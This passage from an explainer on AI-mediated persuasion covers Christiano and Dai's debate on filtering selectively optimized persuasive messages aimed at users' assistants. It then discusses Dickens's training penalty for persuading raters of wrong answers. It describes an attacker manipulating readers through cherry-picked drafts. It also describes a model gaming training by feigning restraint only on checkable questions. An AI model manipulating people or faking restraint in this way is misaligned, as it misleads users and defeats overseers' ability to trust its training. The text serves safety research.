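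The charity's method is also hard to detect from a single message. Christiano considered an attacker who samples a few things that a person might naturally say and sends whichever pushes the reader furthest. The defender can see that the message pushes hard toward a conclusion, but it can't see the rejected samples, so it doesn't know whether the conclusion has good support or the attacker has been selective. Christiano thought that a defender would notice after several messages that the errors kept leaning the same way.

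One letter may sometimes be enough for the assistant to suspect selection. Suppose it can estimate how persuasive ordinary letters on the subject are for this reader. An ordinary letter has a 0.1% chance of being in the top thousandth, while the best of a thousand drafts has a 63% chance. Even if only one letter in a hundred comes from the charity or others like it, a letter in the top thousandth has an 86% chance of having been selected.

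The charity could avoid suspicion by sending a draft from around the 90th percentile. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, that draft is 1.3 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.2 for the best of a thousand. So even an imperfect filter could force the charity to select much less strongly. But the filter would be just as likely to flag the work of an honest and exceptionally gifted writer, or an argument that persuades people because it is new and right.

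Dai saw a larger problem with filters. He imagined one that models what each person would naturally say and flags anything unusual. If someone changed her mind in an unexpected direction, her own assistant might warn her that telling a friend would make his assistant more likely to block her. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predict people will say. If the filters were wrong at the start, people might never correct them, because the filters would flag each attempt as an attack.

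Christiano replied that he would rather look at what a message does to the reader than guess whether its sender has been compromised. He also saw filtering as a minor part of the defence, alongside reputations, legal liability and decisions about whom to talk to. People could, for example, tell their assistants not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. That protects the donor's assistant but leaves her with fewer people to learn from.

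The two disagree most about whether a message's bad effects can be recognized. If an attack relies on a false claim or a threat, the assistant can explain what is wrong with it. Dai had in mind an ordinary-looking conversation about ethics that leads to a false conclusion through an error that neither the user nor the assistant can find. He thought that to find it, they would first have to know which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true philosophical conclusions. Two equally capable systems can both predict that a letter will convince the donor, even if neither can determine whether the donor should be convinced.

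### Penalizing persuasive mistakes

Training could change the persuader itself, which filters do not. In a 2026 forum post, Michael Dickens sketched a way to train models to be good at supporting correct answers and bad at persuading people of wrong ones. People rate a model's answers as usual, but when someone approves an answer that is provably wrong, that approval counts against the model in training.

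Suppose the model gains 1 point for winning approval with a right answer and loses λ points for winning it with a wrong one. If the model has a probability p of being right, trying to win approval has an expected reward of

p − λ(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, persuasion pays when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 4, when it is more than 80% likely. Ordinary training on approval sets λ at −1, so that persuading people of a mistake earns as much as persuading them of the truth.

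This goes further than rewarding correct answers, as Wen and colleagues did, because the model receives no penalty for a wrong answer that people reject and a large penalty for one that convinces them. The penalties in the courtroom experiments punished particular tactics that an auditor had to recognize, whereas here the trainer needs only the right answer and the rating.

For moral questions, the proposal relies on the habit spreading. The trainer can apply the penalty in mathematics or history, but has to hope that the model will also avoid pressing moral conclusions it has little reason to believe. Dickens mentions emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow way begins to behave badly in many others. Such cases suggest that the effects of narrow training can spread, though the effect in these cases is bad behaviour. Forethought's plan to choose methods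 on checkable questions and then trust them on philosophical ones relies on a similar hope, but this proposal requires more, since the model must carry over a restraint as well as a skill.

Dickens expects his proposal to fail for the same reasons that reinforcement learning is probably inadequate for making AI systems safe in general, and he isn't sure whether it would reduce the danger or increase it. He wants a model that really is bad at persuading people of falsehoods, but a model could earn the same reward by pretending to be. For example, it could learn to recognize the kinds of question that trainers can check and hold back only on those. In *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, he had already warned that training models in philosophy could make such misbehaviour harder to catch, because it is hard to tell whether a philosophical position is correct.
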